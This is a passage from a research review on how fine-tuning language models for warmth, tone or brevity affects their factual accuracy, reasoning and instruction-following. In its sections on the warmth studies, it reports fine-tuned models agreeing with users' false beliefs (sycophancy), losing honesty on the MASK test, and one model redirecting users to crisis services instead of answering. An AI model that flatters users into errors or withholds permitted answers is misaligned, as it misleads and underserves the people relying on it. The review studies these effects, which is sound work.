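Ibrahim and colleagues also added remarks to the questions, such as "I'm feeling down about everything lately." The gap between warm and initial models widened from 7.43 to 8.87 points when the user expressed an emotion, and to 11.9 when the emotion was sadness. Telling the model that the stakes were high or low made no difference on average. When the user deferred to the model's expertise, the gap narrowed to 5.24 points.

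In the test for sycophancy, the user suggested a wrong answer, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London." Both the warm and the initial models did worse, and the warm models' error rate was 11 percentage points higher than that of the initial models. When the user also expressed emotion, the gap was 12.1 points.

Reluctance to contradict the user's stated belief accounts for less than a third of that 11-point gap. In the regression that Ibrahim and colleagues published with the earlier version, the warm models' error rate was already 7.6 points higher when the user stated no belief, and a wrong suggestion from the user widened the gap by another 3.4 points.

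Agreeableness is a little hard to separate from inaccuracy on TruthfulQA, because a question can suggest a false answer even when the user doesn't endorse it. A model that has become more agreeable might accept the idea behind "Can coughing stop a heart attack?" But agreeableness can't be the whole explanation, because the warm models also lost accuracy on TriviaQA and MedQA, where most questions don't suggest a false answer.

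### Multiple-choice scores mostly held

Ibrahim and colleagues report that warm models performed about as well as the original ones on MMLU and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, except that Llama-8B fell 8.6 points on MMLU. GPT-4o is arguably a second exception, because its MMLU score fell from 84.3 to 82.2 per cent and the 95 per cent intervals around the two scores don't overlap.

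The two kinds of test also showed losses in different models. Mistral-Small lost 15 points on free-text questions and nothing on MMLU, while Llama-8B lost almost nothing on free-text questions and 8.6 points on MMLU. If warmth training simply erased knowledge, the same models should have lost accuracy on both.

The unchanged MMLU scores of Mistral-Small and Qwen-32B suggest that these models still have the knowledge but have become less likely to state it. The scores don't prove this, because picking an option is easier than producing an answer. Llama-8B's lower MMLU score has several possible causes. One is simply that the parser used to mark the test may have failed to read some of a chattier model's choices.

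### Length, refusals and the cold control

The warm models' replies averaged 734 characters, compared with 877 for the initial models. Across all replies, each additional 100 characters was associated with an error rate 0.32 percentage points lower, so the difference in length accounts for less than half a point. Controlling for length reduces the warmth effect from 7.43 to 6.99 points. However, the link between length and errors is a correlation, not the result of an experiment that varied length. Character counts also include both sympathy and information, so a warm reply that is 16 per cent shorter may have lost more than 16 per cent of its factual content.

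Refusals also complicate the comparison. Ibrahim and colleagues excluded them from the scores on every test except Disinfo, where they counted a refusal as correct. In figures from the paper's earlier version, Llama-8B refused 708 of 14,000 MedQA prompts before warmth training and 56 after it, while Llama-70B went from 633 to 50. The warm Llamas therefore answered questions that the original models had refused, and these were probably harder than average. But the other three models rarely refused before or after training. Even if both Llamas got all the extra questions wrong, that would explain less than 2 points of the 8.6-point difference on MedQA.

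As the main check, the team trained cold versions of Qwen-32B, Llama-70B and GPT-4o. The training data were the same rewritten replies, which GPT-4o had stripped of warmth to make them direct, concise and emotionally neutral. Across the conditions, the cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the initial models' to 13 points lower. In the earlier version of the paper by Ibrahim and colleagues, Qwen-32B's accuracy on plain questions fell 1.2 points after cold training and 9.7 after warm training. Llama-70B's accuracy rose 7.1 points after cold training and fell 4.8 after warm training.

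The warm and cold models were trained on the same conversations, with replies written by GPT-4o in both versions. The two open models, Qwen-32B and Llama-70B, also used the same training settings for both versions, so the gap between warm and cold shows that the style of the training replies changed their accuracy. The comparison is weaker for GPT-4o because its cold version needed a lower learning rate to train stably, so training may have changed it less.

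The cold control doesn't show how much training lowers accuracy when the style stays the same, because coldness is a style too. Llama-70B's gain suggests that practice at being direct helps on these tests. In principle, training of any kind could lower scores by 5 points and directness could raise them by 5, which would make cold training look harmless. The two effects would have to cancel by coincidence in both Qwen-32B and GPT-4o, so this probably isn't the main explanation, but only a neutral control can rule it out. The team also didn't train cold versions of Llama-8B, which had the big MMLU loss, or Mistral-Small, which had the biggest loss on plain questions.

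### The neutral control

Shi and colleagues rebuilt the ShareGPT dataset at about ten times the size, with 15,870 conversations, and made three versions. They kept ChatGPT's original replies in the neutral version and rewrote them for the warm version using the earlier study's warmth instructions. In the adaptive version, the tone depends on the request, so coding questions get direct replies and personal problems get warm ones.

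They trained Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and a DeepSeek-R1 model of the same size on each version, using LoRA with rank 16, a learning rate of 0.00002 and one pass through the data. They then tested the models on 790 TruthfulQA questions in the two-option form and 500 TriviaQA questions, which they scored by matching the model's short answer to the expected one.

The table gives the scores in per cent. The last column is the smallest gap between the warm and neutral models that would be statistically significant at the 95 per cent level if the two had answered separate sets of questions.

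| Model and test | Initial | Neutral | Warm | Warm minus neutral | Gap needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, TruthfulQA | 74 | 65 | 65 | 0 | 4.7 |
| Qwen, TruthfulQA | 82 | 73 | 76 | +3 | 4.3 |
| DeepSeek, TruthfulQA | 73 | 70 | 71 | +1 | 4.5 |
| Llama, TriviaQA | 66 | 64 | 60 | −4 | 6.0 |
| Qwen, TriviaQA | 54 | 49 | 45 | −4 | 6.2 |
| DeepSeek, TriviaQA | 49 | 35 | 44 | +9 | 6.0 |

Neutral training alone lowered Llama's and Qwen's TruthfulQA scores by 9 points each and DeepSeek's TriviaQA score by 14, all well beyond sampling error. Without the neutral control, readers would have wrongly attributed a 9-point loss in the warm Llama to warmth.

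The warm DeepSeek model's 9-point lead on TriviaQA is the only one of the six differences between warm and neutral that clearly exceeds sampling error. The warm Llama and Qwen models scored 4 points below their neutral versions on the same test, which may or may not be sampling error. The warm and neutral versions answered the same 500 questions, so a net loss of 20 correct answers would be significant under McNemar's test if there were fewer than about 100 questions that only one version got right. The published totals don't include that count. On average across the three models, warmth made almost no difference on either test.

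Shi and colleagues attribute the loss of accuracy to a mismatch between long, many-sided chats and short test questions, which makes the model worse at what it used to do well. The neutral control partly supports this explanation. It shows that something other than warmth caused most of the loss in these models, but not which property of the conversations was responsible.

### Why the results differ

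The studies have one model in common, Llama-3.1-8B, and their results for it barely conflict. Ibrahim and colleagues found almost no loss on plain free-text questions and an 8.6-point loss on multiple-choice MMLU. Shi and colleagues found a 9-point loss on multiple-choice TruthfulQA, whether or not they trained the model to sound warm. Fine-tuning on ShareGPT probably lowers this small model's multiple-choice scores whatever the tone, so warmth probably had little to do with the MMLU loss.

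Warmth training appeared to reduce accuracy most in Mistral-Small and Qwen-32B, but Shi and colleagues trained no model above 8 billion parameters. Size alone doesn't predict the loss, since Llama-70B lost about half as much accuracy as Qwen-32B. Neither study ran a neutral control on Mistral-Small or Qwen-32B, so the newer results can't overturn the older ones for those two models.

Scoring is probably the next most important difference. Shi and colleagues used TruthfulQA and MedQA as multiple-choice tests. Mistral-Small lost 15 points in free text and none on MMLU, and a loss like that might not show up on such tests. But Shi and colleagues' suite also includes Medical-o1, 700 medical questions that models answer in free text and GPT-4o marks. All three warm models scored within 2 points of the neutral ones on it. A warmth effect as large as the 8.6 points in the earlier study should have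 been visible there, so the test format can't be the only reason the results differ.

Shi and colleagues' scores also seem to depend heavily on whether a model follows formatting instructions. Before fine-tuning, Llama-3.1-8B gets 39 per cent on GSM8K in their study and 77 per cent in the earlier one. They ask the model for a data structure containing only the final number, which probably discourages it from working through the problem, whereas the earlier study had it reason step by step. Training on ordinary chat could make a model less likely to follow such formats, which might explain some of the losses after neutral training, perhaps including DeepSeek's 14-point drop on TriviaQA.

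The newer study also used more training updates, about 500 (15,870 conversations in batches of 32) compared with about 200 in the earlier one, and twice the learning rate. More and larger updates can move a model further from its starting point, whatever the style. This may be why neutral training did so much damage here when cold training did so little to Qwen-32B.

The two controls also differ in who wrote the replies. ChatGPT wrote the neutral replies in 2023 or earlier, while the warm ones are rewrites by GPT-4o. If GPT-4o also tidied the replies or corrected a few mistakes, those improvements could offset a loss of accuracy caused by warmth. The cold control avoids this problem because GPT-4o wrote both the warm and the cold replies, but it includes no neutral replies for comparison. A better control would have the same model paraphrase every reply without changing its tone. Running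 that on Mistral-Small and Qwen-32B, with free-text questions, would do much to settle the disagreement.

### Training data that resembles the tests

To check their explanation, Shi and colleagues built a smaller dataset of 4,803 examples. The prompts came from ten sources closer to the tests, including the training portions of GSM8K and MedQA and a set of counselling questions. GPT-4o wrote one set of replies that were warm throughout and another with the tone matched to the source: direct for mathematics and law, firm for users who had made a mistake, professional for medicine and safety, and warm for emotional support.

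The losses mostly disappeared after uniformly warm training. Llama and DeepSeek scored the same as before on both TruthfulQA and TriviaQA, while Qwen lost 2 points on the first and 3 on the second. Neither test had contributed training examples, so training on the tests doesn't explain these scores. This is good evidence that a model can learn to sound warm without a measurable loss of factual accuracy, at least at this size and on these tests.

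The result from the smaller dataset is weaker evidence for the mismatch explanation. Training on it took about 150 updates instead of 500, and GPT-4o wrote all the replies from scratch. Either difference could have reduced the damage, and this dataset had no neutral version for comparison.

Uniformly warm training still lowered honesty scores on MASK, by 23 points for Llama, 9 for Qwen and 13 for DeepSeek. MASK tests whether a model contradicts its own beliefs when a prompt pushes it to, for instance by requesting an article that calls the moon landing a hoax. All three models scored higher when trained on matched tones, but only the gaps for Llama and Qwen exceed sampling error on 125 prompts, and the matched replies also included practice in correcting people. Warm models trained on the larger ShareGPT dataset scored higher than neutral ones on the same test, so there is no consistent pattern.

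Shi and colleagues also tested the models with emotional users, using a benchmark called EmoFact. It adds a sad, angry, happy or desperate sentence before or after each of 1,664 test questions, making eight versions of each. On TriviaQA, warmth training did not make the models noticeably more sensitive to these sentences. The sentences lowered accuracy by 4 points for the initial Llama and 5 for the warm one, and by 4 points for the initial DeepSeek and 1 for the warm one.

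The largest drop on any of EmoFact's tests was in the initial Llama, which had no warmth training. Its medical reasoning score fell from 43 to 29 per cent, partly because it sometimes directed the user to crisis services instead of answering. The warm Llama's score fell only from 53 to 49 per cent.

These results are compatible with the finding that sadness widens the gap, because the team ran EmoFact only on the models trained on the smaller dataset, which had lost little accuracy to begin with, and not on the warm models trained on ShareGPT. The team's sycophancy test is also inconclusive. It covers philosophy, politics and research opinions, and Llama already sided with the user 96 per cent of the time before fine-tuning, so it could hardly get worse.

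### Warmth from a prompt alone

A system prompt, the standing instructions placed before a conversation, can make a model sound warm without changing its parameters, so forgetting can't explain any drop in accuracy under a warm prompt.

Ibrahim and colleagues also put their warmth instructions in the prompts of Llama-70B, Qwen-32B and GPT-4o, and found accuracy losses that were similar to those from fine-tuning but smaller and less consistent. In an earlier version of the paper, which covers only the first two models, the warm prompt lowered Qwen-32B's accuracy by 4.1 points on plain questions and 9.3 when the user stated a false belief, compared with 9.7 and 13.2 for fine-tuning. Prompting doesn't change a model's weights, so much of Qwen-32B's loss can arise without any loss of knowledge. Llama-70B gained 4.4 points on plain questions with the warm prompt, so for that model a warm tone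 isn't enough to cause errors.

Shi and colleagues tried the same instructions on smaller models. Llama-8B's TruthfulQA score fell from 74 to 58 per cent, a bigger drop than any fine-tuning produced in their study, while GPT-4o-mini's barely changed. On TriviaQA, GPT-4o-mini's score fell from 73 to 62 per cent, while Llama-8B's rose slightly. Some of GPT-4o-mini's drop may come from marking by exact match.

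Results from their other prompts suggest that accuracy doesn't depend mainly on the amount of warmth. One prompt made emotional connection the model's highest priority. Both models' replies to counselling questions were then rated more empathetic than with the earlier study's instructions, but GPT-4o-mini still scored 72 per cent on TriviaQA and Llama-8B still scored 68 per cent on TruthfulQA. The earlier instructions also ask for a casual style, as if to a trusted friend, and that informality may account for some of the lost accuracy. A prompt that put accuracy first and warmth second raised both models' TruthfulQA scores above their starting levels.

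Prompting experiments on agreement with users' opinions also give mixed results. In *Too Nice to Tell the Truth*, Shah, Mishra and Silpasuwanchai (2026) had 13 small models play 275 characters, from confrontational critics to accommodating mediators, and respond to users seeking agreement with an opinion. In nine of the models, more agreeable characters agreed with the user more often. But most models agreed less when playing a character than when playing none. Llama-3.1-8B agreed 36 per cent of the time by default, but only 5 per cent on average across the characters. The default assistant can therefore be more sycophantic than most personas, although the experiment measured agreement with opinions rather than factual accuracy.

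Tone and agreement are still linked in much stronger models. *FIGS* (2026) tested eight models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, in conversations where the right reply must be both honest and kind. A prompt to prioritise accuracy reduced sycophancy in every model, but seven of the eight also became significantly more likely to be cold when the user deserved some sympathy.

### Smaller experiments

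Shi and colleagues also trained one model, Qwen2.5-7B, with reinforcement learning that rewarded empathy. The model learned from its own replies, so the outcome can't be due to training on another model's text. Its empathy rating rose from 3.6 to 3.9 out of 5. TruthfulQA stayed at 77 per cent, while TriviaQA fell from 35 to 29 per cent, a drop at the edge of sampling error. The result only hints that the training reduced recall, because there was one training run and no comparison reward.

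*Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) studied the attitudes that models of up to about 8 billion parameters pick up from emotional first-person text, and used TruthfulQA as a control. In one comparison, TruthfulQA accuracy was 1.5 to 5.5 points lower in all five runs, but the result was not statistically significant. Three of those runs used Llama-3.1-8B with different random seeds, and their differences of 2.5, 2.0 and 1.5 points roughly indicate how much results can vary between training runs. The same comparison showed much larger differences in social reasoning, of 8 to 14 points.

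*Fine-tuning on simulated data outperforms prompting for agent tone of voice* (Marquardt and Brule, 2025) reports that training a small model to sound conversational did not reduce the quality of its content. Marquardt and Brule trained a Llama model with 1 billion parameters on up to 9,000 question-and-answer pairs, which Gemini 2.0 Flash had written in a conversational tone from Wikipedia passages. Training raised the share of replies that were easy enough to read to count as conversational from 23 per cent to about 97 per cent.

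They didn't measure accuracy, though. They used another model to turn each reply and its reference answer into vectors that represent their meaning, and compared the two. The similarity rose from 0.79 to about 0.85, but the reference answers were conversational too, so learning the style could raise the score by itself. This measure is also not very sensitive to facts. For example, one training question is about why a particular swimming pool closed. According to the reference answer, the owner's widow shut it in 1967, a year after he died. A fluent reply with the wrong year and the wrong relative would probably score nearly as well as a correct one, because it would still be about the same pool, family and closure.

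## Losses from shorter answers and unfamiliar ways of reasoning

The neutral models that Shi, Mehreen and colleagues trained lost accuracy even though nobody had changed the tone of their training replies. SFT also teaches a model the length of its training answers and the style of reasoning in them, along with their content. Experiments from 2026 suggest that either the length or the reasoning style can lower scores a lot, even when the answers are good.

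### Training on one-sentence answers

Shi, Kou and Zhou (2026), a different team from the one behind the neutral control, fine-tuned three chat models of 3 to 4 billion parameters to teach them new facts in *InstructReplay*. They tuned each model separately on facts from energy and engineering documents and on facts from biomedical articles published after the models came out, which made six tuned models. Each training set had 9,600 questions with answers. Training went through the set once, in 300 updates that could change every parameter. The training answers averaged about 30 tokens, while the models' own answers to general instructions averaged about 340.

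The table shows what happened on five general benchmarks, averaged over the six tuned models.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Change in score (points) | Median words before | Median words after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Instructions that a program can check | −44.9 | 190 | 20 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 27 kinds of difficult task, mostly reasoning | −36.0 | 122 | 54 |
| HumanEval+ | Short programs | −30.5 | 46 | 23 |
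| MATH-500 | Mathematics problems | −28.0 | 242 | 42 |
| MMLU | Multiple-choice knowledge | −0.4 | – | – |

Scores on the four benchmarks that need a written answer fell by 35 points on average. MMLU scores, which the team based on the likelihood the model gave each answer option, changed by no more than 3 points in every case. The MMLU test had only 285 questions, so a loss of a few points in any one model could have gone unnoticed, but a loss close to 35 points would have been noticed.

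IFEval includes a request for an all-lowercase letter urging a friend to vote. SmolLM3, the smallest of the three, originally wrote a 155-word letter in lowercase. After the biomedical training, its response was "Please go and vote in the upcoming election." This isn't a letter, and the capital P breaks the lowercase rule.

The model's accuracy on the biomedical questions rose by 21 points as it learned the new facts, but its IFEval score fell from 71 to 9 per cent. Every training answer stopped after a sentence or so, and the model learned to stop there on requests of all kinds, even though the corpus contained no directions to ignore instructions about letters.

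Stopping early clearly makes a chat model worse at mathematics, because the model works through the problem in its reply and each step it writes becomes input for the next. *Short-Path Prompting in LLMs* (2025) compares this default to a hidden prompt to think step by step, and finds that reasoning becomes unstable when users ask for brief replies. Training a model to answer in one sentence has much the same effect as asking it for a brief reply to every question.

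### How much of the loss comes from length

Much of the fall on BIG-Bench Hard came from replies that the parser couldn't read. Their share rose from 6 per cent before training to 45 per cent after it. The score is the readable share of replies multiplied by the accuracy among them, and the team's counts give

$$0.94 \times 0.76 = 0.71 \ \text{ before}, \qquad 0.55 \times 0.64 = 0.35 \ \text{ after}.$$

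If the readable replies had stayed 76 per cent accurate, the score would have been 42 per cent, so unreadable replies account for about 29 of the 36 points lost. The other 7 or so points look like a real decline in correctness, unless the readable replies happened to be on harder questions. The counts don't show how many unreadable replies contained a right answer in the wrong format.

Shi, Kou and Zhou then compared 60 models tuned on the same facts by ten different methods. They ranked the models by how much of their original reply length they had kept, and separately by how well their accuracy had held up. Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated, was highest for BIG-Bench Hard (0.84), followed by MATH-500 (0.81) and IFEval (0.77). So the models whose replies shrank most generally lost the most accuracy.

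The pattern also appears in individual questions. On mathematics problems that the initial model had solved, the tuned models failed 84 per cent of the time when their reply was less than a quarter as long as the original, 17 per cent when it was about the same length, and 37 per cent when it was more than a quarter longer. However, a longer reply may just be a sign that the model was having trouble with the problem.

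Little of the drop in IFEval scores came from instructions about length. The pass rate fell by 11 points on those instructions, 55 points on instructions about format, and 77 points on instructions about how a reply must begin or end.

These are still correlations. A method that keeps replies long may preserve other habits too, and length could be a proxy for all of them. In one comparison, the team tried to protect the models by mixing general instructions into the training, with answers either from a public dataset or from the model itself. With the dataset's answers, mathematics solutions kept their full original length, but the score still fell by 4.3 points. With the model's own answers, it fell by 0.2. The test had only 100 problems, so this is only modest evidence that matching the length isn't enough.

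Short answers are not always harmful. *Don't Overthink it* (2025) describes training Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct on the shortest, longest or random solutions from a set of ten worked solutions for each of 1,000 problems. The version trained on the shortest solutions beat the other two on three hard benchmarks and roughly tied with them on a fourth. Those solutions still contained the reasoning, which the 30-token answers mostly lacked.

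### What carries over to a style corpus

The answers in the InstructReplay corpus were factual and about a tenth as long as the models' own. One-line forum replies are similarly short, so fine-tuning on them would probably do similar harm to mathematics and instruction-following. Fine-tuning on a Victorian essayist's prose wouldn't do this harm, although it might make replies too long.

The warm models of Ibrahim and colleagues wrote replies averaging 84 per cent of their original length, which is within the range where tuned models failed least. This agrees with their regression, in which length explained very little. This kind of collapse probably didn't cause those models' loss of accuracy.

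Training on short answers doesn't guarantee short replies. *Brevity is the soul of sustainability* (2025) reports an attempt to make Phi-3-mini less wordy by training it with LoRA on human-written answers. Its replies became about 25 per cent longer relative to the reference answers. One possible explanation in the paper is that fine-tuning disrupted the model's ability to end its replies at the right point. A model's owner therefore has to measure reply length after tuning.

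Testing a model early in its training could also exaggerate the loss. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that performance outside the training subject can dip early and then recover as training goes on. But they trained on long worked solutions, which give a model practice in reasoning. There is less reason to expect a recovery with one-sentence answers, which don't give that practice.

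Because longer answers tend to score lower on TruthfulQA, the same terse corpus could plausibly raise a TruthfulQA score and ruin a mathematics score.

### Training on another model's chat answers

Training on full-length answers can also do harm if a different model wrote them. In experiments published in May 2026, researchers had one model (the teacher) answer everyday requests from Alpaca, a public chat dataset, then used LoRA to train another model (the student) on the answers. The students included Qwen models with 4 to 235 billion parameters, a 70-billion-parameter Llama and DeepSeek-V3.1. The researchers tested them on 200 problems from each of MMLU, IFEval, MATH-500 and a set of olympiad mathematics questions.

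Scores on MMLU and IFEval mostly held. On the two mathematics tests, some students did much worse, with bigger drops on harder problems. The loss varied widely between pairs of models. Alpaca includes a few simple mathematics problems, but removing them made no difference, so the students hadn't just copied bad mathematics.

The two sets of experiments differ on IFEval. Scores collapsed after training on one-sentence facts but mostly held up after training on another model's chat answers. This makes sense if the causes are different. Chat answers are long enough to contain a letter or a list, so the student model keeps the habits that IFEval checks. It seems to lose something that matters only over a long chain of reasoning.

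### Four explanations for the lost mathematics

The researchers tested four possible causes.

A weak teacher probably makes the losses worse, but it isn't the main cause. A student might pick up a worse model's mistakes along with its style, but Qwen models also got worse after training on answers from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, which are both stronger than they are. Students tended to lose more when the teacher was weaker, though Llama models, which are poor at mathematics, drove most of this trend, and without them the correlation fell to 0.389. The line fitted through all the student-teacher pairs also predicted a substantial loss from a teacher exactly as good as the student.

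**Surprising data.** Text that a model finds improbable produces large updates, which might knock it off course. The usual measure is perplexity,

$$\exp\left(\frac{L}{T}\right),$$

where $L$ is the loss on a text and $T$ its number of tokens. A model that gives every token a probability of 0.5 has a perplexity of 2, and one that gives every token 0.01 has a perplexity of 100. The perplexity of the teacher's answers was only weakly related to the damage. The researchers also trained students on lists of three-digit numbers that the teacher had written. The lists had a higher perplexity than the chat answers and did much less harm. This is mildly good news for anyone with an eccentric style corpus, since text can be very unlike a model's usual output without hurting its mathematics.

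The researchers tested whether training on the teacher's text acts like random noise in the student's parameters. They trained students on an even mixture of examples in the student's own mode and the teacher's mode, with a label in the system prompt marking the mode. At test time, the students lost ability only under the teacher's label. Noise would have made them worse under both labels, so it doesn't explain the loss in these models. But when the researchers repeated the test with full fine-tuning, the 70-billion-parameter Llama did get worse under both labels, and they had no good explanation for this.

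**An unfamiliar reasoning style.** The researchers defined reasoning style as the phrases, layout, order of steps and checks that a model uses when it solves a problem. Developers train a model to reach right answers in its own style, so it may be bad at reaching them in another. Qwen models normally set out their mathematics with headings and typeset formulas, but they stopped doing so after training on answers from an 8-billion-parameter Llama, which seldom uses that format in chat.

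Several results support this last explanation. The researchers started a damaged Qwen model's reply with the opening of a solution written by the original Qwen, then let the model continue. Its performance recovered much faster than that of Llama models given the same openings, so the openings did more than give away part of the solution. The researchers also took two Qwen3 models that can reason privately before answering and trained them only on answers, with the reasoning switched off. The models kept their ability when reasoning was switched back on.

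The researchers also put examples of the teacher's answers in the prompt during training and removed them afterwards, so that the student model would associate the unfamiliar style with the prompt. This prevented much of the damage in two students and worked less well in two others. Examples from a different model never helped.

The researchers considered these results compelling together, though each was weak alone, which seems about right. Their strongest evidence came from trying to undo the damage.

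### A little retraining recovers most of the loss

The researchers then briefly trained the damaged students on answers each student had given to ordinary chat requests before its training on the teacher. These answers were unrelated to the tests, but performance usually returned quickly to its earlier level. A few generic chat answers can't teach a model olympiad mathematics, so the students must still have had the ability.

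After full fine-tuning, the Qwen students recovered completely, but the large Llama model remained somewhat worse. Reinforcement learning on the mathematics problems, another possible way to draw out the hidden ability, worked only some of the time. Giving a damaged Qwen model up to 64 attempts at each olympiad problem narrowed the gap to the original but did not quite close it.

*Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026) found something similar in models that had practised repeatedly on the same solutions and whose reasoning then broke down in a later round of fine-tuning. The broken models were trained on correct solutions written by the base model. Under a criterion set in advance, their reasoning would count as suppressed, not lost, if five updates closed three-quarters of the gap, and the paper concluded that it was suppressed. The same updates barely changed a comparison model that hadn't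 had the repeated practice, so they weren't simply teaching the models mathematics.

This is only partly reassuring, because a suppressed ability is as useless as a missing one to someone who tunes a model and starts using it. Brief retraining on the model's old answers might also weaken the style that the tuning was meant to produce, and none of these experiments measured whether it does.

### Pirate speech

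One of the May 2026 experiments closely resembles ordinary style training. The researchers told each model in a system prompt to talk like a pirate and collected its answers. They then trained the same model on those answers without the prompt, which teaches it to talk like a pirate by default. For comparison, they trained each model on its own answers in its normal voice.

Training the models to talk like pirates lowered their scores little or not at all, except on IFEval. The researchers attributed that drop to the test itself, which penalises features of pirate talk. For example, a reply that has to end with an exact phrase fails if the model adds "Arr" after it.

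Some of an IFEval loss may also come from the training itself rather than the voice. In Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation*, Qwen3-32B's IFEval score fell after it trained on its own ordinary answers. The company's explanation is that random variation in the first updates moves the model slightly away from its saved answers, and the mismatch then grows because the model keeps changing while it trains on the same saved answers.

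The pirate result is the best evidence so far that a strong voice needn't damage reasoning when the model writes the training text itself. It also suggests that when an experiment uses another model's rewrites, any loss of accuracy may well come from the change of author. But a model that talks like a pirate can say "ye" instead of "you" and still solve an equation in the usual order. Other styles interfere more with how a model works through a problem.

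*Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* studies models trained on their own solutions, which they wrote while they could see the right answer. Those solutions were concise and confident. Training on them shortened the models' reasoning and made them worse at problems unlike the ones they had trained on. According to TechTalks' *The paradox of LLM self-distillation* (2026), words like "wait" and "perhaps" keep other possibilities open while the model narrows them down. A model that has learned to leave them out commits to an answer too early and has little chance to correct itself.

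So self-written training data isn't automatically safe. Training a model to write in a boastful or aphoristic style, which leaves out expressions of doubt, is probably a greater risk to its reasoning than training it to write like a pirate.

### Remembering facts

None of these experiments on lost reasoning tested a model's free-text answers to general factual questions. MMLU scores mostly held steady, but in one test a program compared the probabilities of the answer options, and in the other the model wrote a single token. Neither is much like answering a TriviaQA question in a sentence.

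Training a model to stop showing its working should do little harm to its recall of facts, such as the capital of Australia, because recall needs little reasoning. *To CoT or not to CoT?* (2024) found that writing out intermediate steps helps mainly with mathematics and symbolic problems, where a model has to carry out operations and keep track of the results.

Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, tested models whose private reasoning can be switched on and off, and found that reasoning helped even on simple questions that need no chain of deduction. They also replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Accuracy on a cleaned version of SimpleQA was 20.6 per cent with reasoning off and 26.2 per cent with this filler, so the extra computation helped by itself.

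Related facts helped as well. Without reasoning, the model got the tenth king of Nepal wrong, but it got him right once the earlier kings had been listed. Related facts helped even when the researchers put them in the prompt and left reasoning off. It might therefore matter a little whether a style gives the answer or the background first. Background can also lead the model to a wrong answer. Chains of reasoning with at least one false fact led to a correct answer 26 per cent of the time, against 41 per cent for those with none. Hard questions produce more false facts and more wrong answers, but a smaller gap remained when Gekhman and colleagues compared answers to the same question.

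Much of this may not apply to a small chat model. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) separated facts that a model has stored from facts it can readily state, counting a fact as stored if the model could complete the original Wikipedia passage. In models trained to reason before answering, reasoning recovered 40 to 65 per cent of the facts that were stored but not directly available. Google's Gemma 3 chat models have no such training. Asking the versions with 4 to 27 billion parameters to think step by step made them more likely to be right at least once in eight attempts, but less likely to be right consistently. If such a model stopped reasoning step by step, its score on a test with one attempt per question would probably not fall much.

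Style fine-tuning puts a model that reasons before answering at greater risk, because a style corpus normally contains only finished answers. *Reasoning-Trace Collapse* (2026) reports that Qwen3 models soon stopped producing valid reasoning when trained on fewer than 3,000 chemistry examples without reasoning, while their chemistry scores went up. However, the two Qwen3 models in the May 2026 experiments kept their ability after similar training. Details of the training format may explain the difference. A model's owner can check for lost reasoning by counting how many replies still contain any.

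The form of the training answers can also affect scores on multiple-choice knowledge tests. When Shi, Kou and Zhou mixed the public dataset's answers into SmolLM3's training, its MMLU score fell by 18 points in one run and 12 in the other. The model had picked up some of the dataset's formatting, including an empty reasoning block at the start of many answers. The team removed the block and retrained, but the score didn't recover. They couldn't tell whether formatting, answer length, answer quality or lost knowledge was responsible. The other two models lost almost nothing, so the problem may be specific to SmolLM3.

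The warmth experiments fit these explanations only in part. Warm models lost more accuracy on MedQA, where the cases require some reasoning, than on TriviaQA, as we would expect if training had damaged their reasoning. But they lost almost as much on TruthfulQA, which hardly needs reasoning. Training on another model's text can't explain the gap between the warm and cold models either, because GPT-4o wrote the replies for both. The content of the warm replies, and the attitudes they teach, are more likely causes.

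## What a style corpus teaches besides style

A corpus chosen for its style also contains claims about the world. False claims, such as an essayist's mistaken belief about cholera, are an obvious risk, but even true claims can make the model less accurate if it doesn't already know them. Training on a narrow set of replies can also change the kind of speaker the model imitates, which can affect its answers on subjects the corpus never mentions.

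### Training on facts the model doesn't know

Suppose a training example asks where Benedict is, and the correct answer is Hubbard County. A model that has never learned this might guess Louisiana or New Mexico. Training makes "Hubbard County" more probable, although nothing the model learned earlier supports that answer. After many such examples, the model may learn to give specific answers whether or not it has the information.

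Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested this common conjecture in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* They first had to find out which facts their model, Google's pretrained PaLM 2-S, already knew. For each question, drawn from a large set of short factual questions called EntityQuestions, they collected 170 answers across ten prompts. They counted a fact as unknown if every answer was wrong, and as highly known if the model's most probable answer was right under all ten prompts. By this measure, 36 per cent of the facts were unknown and 24 per cent were highly known.

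They then fine-tuned the model on different mixtures of known and unknown facts. It learned the unknown ones much more slowly. At the best stopping point, after 5 to 10 passes through the data, it had learned few of them, and removing them from the training set made almost no difference to its accuracy. After 50 passes it had memorised the whole set, and the unknown facts had seriously reduced its accuracy.

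The clearest case is a model trained only on unknown facts. Its accuracy on fresh questions fell from 37.5 per cent at the best stopping point to 25.8 per cent after 50 passes. On the highly known facts, which it had reliably got right before fine-tuning, accuracy fell from 95.6 to 55.8 per cent. A model that made 50 passes over highly known facts lost almost nothing on the same questions (98.7 to 98.4 per cent), which suggests that training for that long wasn't harmful by itself.

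A simple regression summarises the results:

$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3K - 8.3U,$$

where $K$ is the number of known facts the model has learned to answer in training, as a share of the whole training set, and $U$ is the same share for unknown facts. In a set that is half known and half unknown, learning all the unknown facts should cost about 4 points. The measured fall between the best stopping point and 50 passes was from 43.0 to 38.8 per cent. The harm also spread to kinds of question that the training hadn't covered, though there the last coefficient was only −3.0.

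These results come from one pretrained model and very short answers. They also suggest that unknown facts matter little in a brief training run. The warmth studies tested models after one or two passes over the training data, so unknown facts probably aren't the main reason their models lost accuracy.

### Obscure facts and neglected names

Fine-tuning on obscure facts can make a model less accurate than fine-tuning on well-known ones, even when the obscure facts aren't new to it. Ghosal, Hashimoto and Raghunathan (2024), in *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction*, fine-tuned Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B on true answers about either well-known or lesser-known subjects. Models trained on the better-known half of the facts scored 7 points higher on MMLU, 6 on PopQA (another set of short factual questions) and 4 on EntityQuestions. Training on well-known facts worked better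 even for answering questions about obscure ones.

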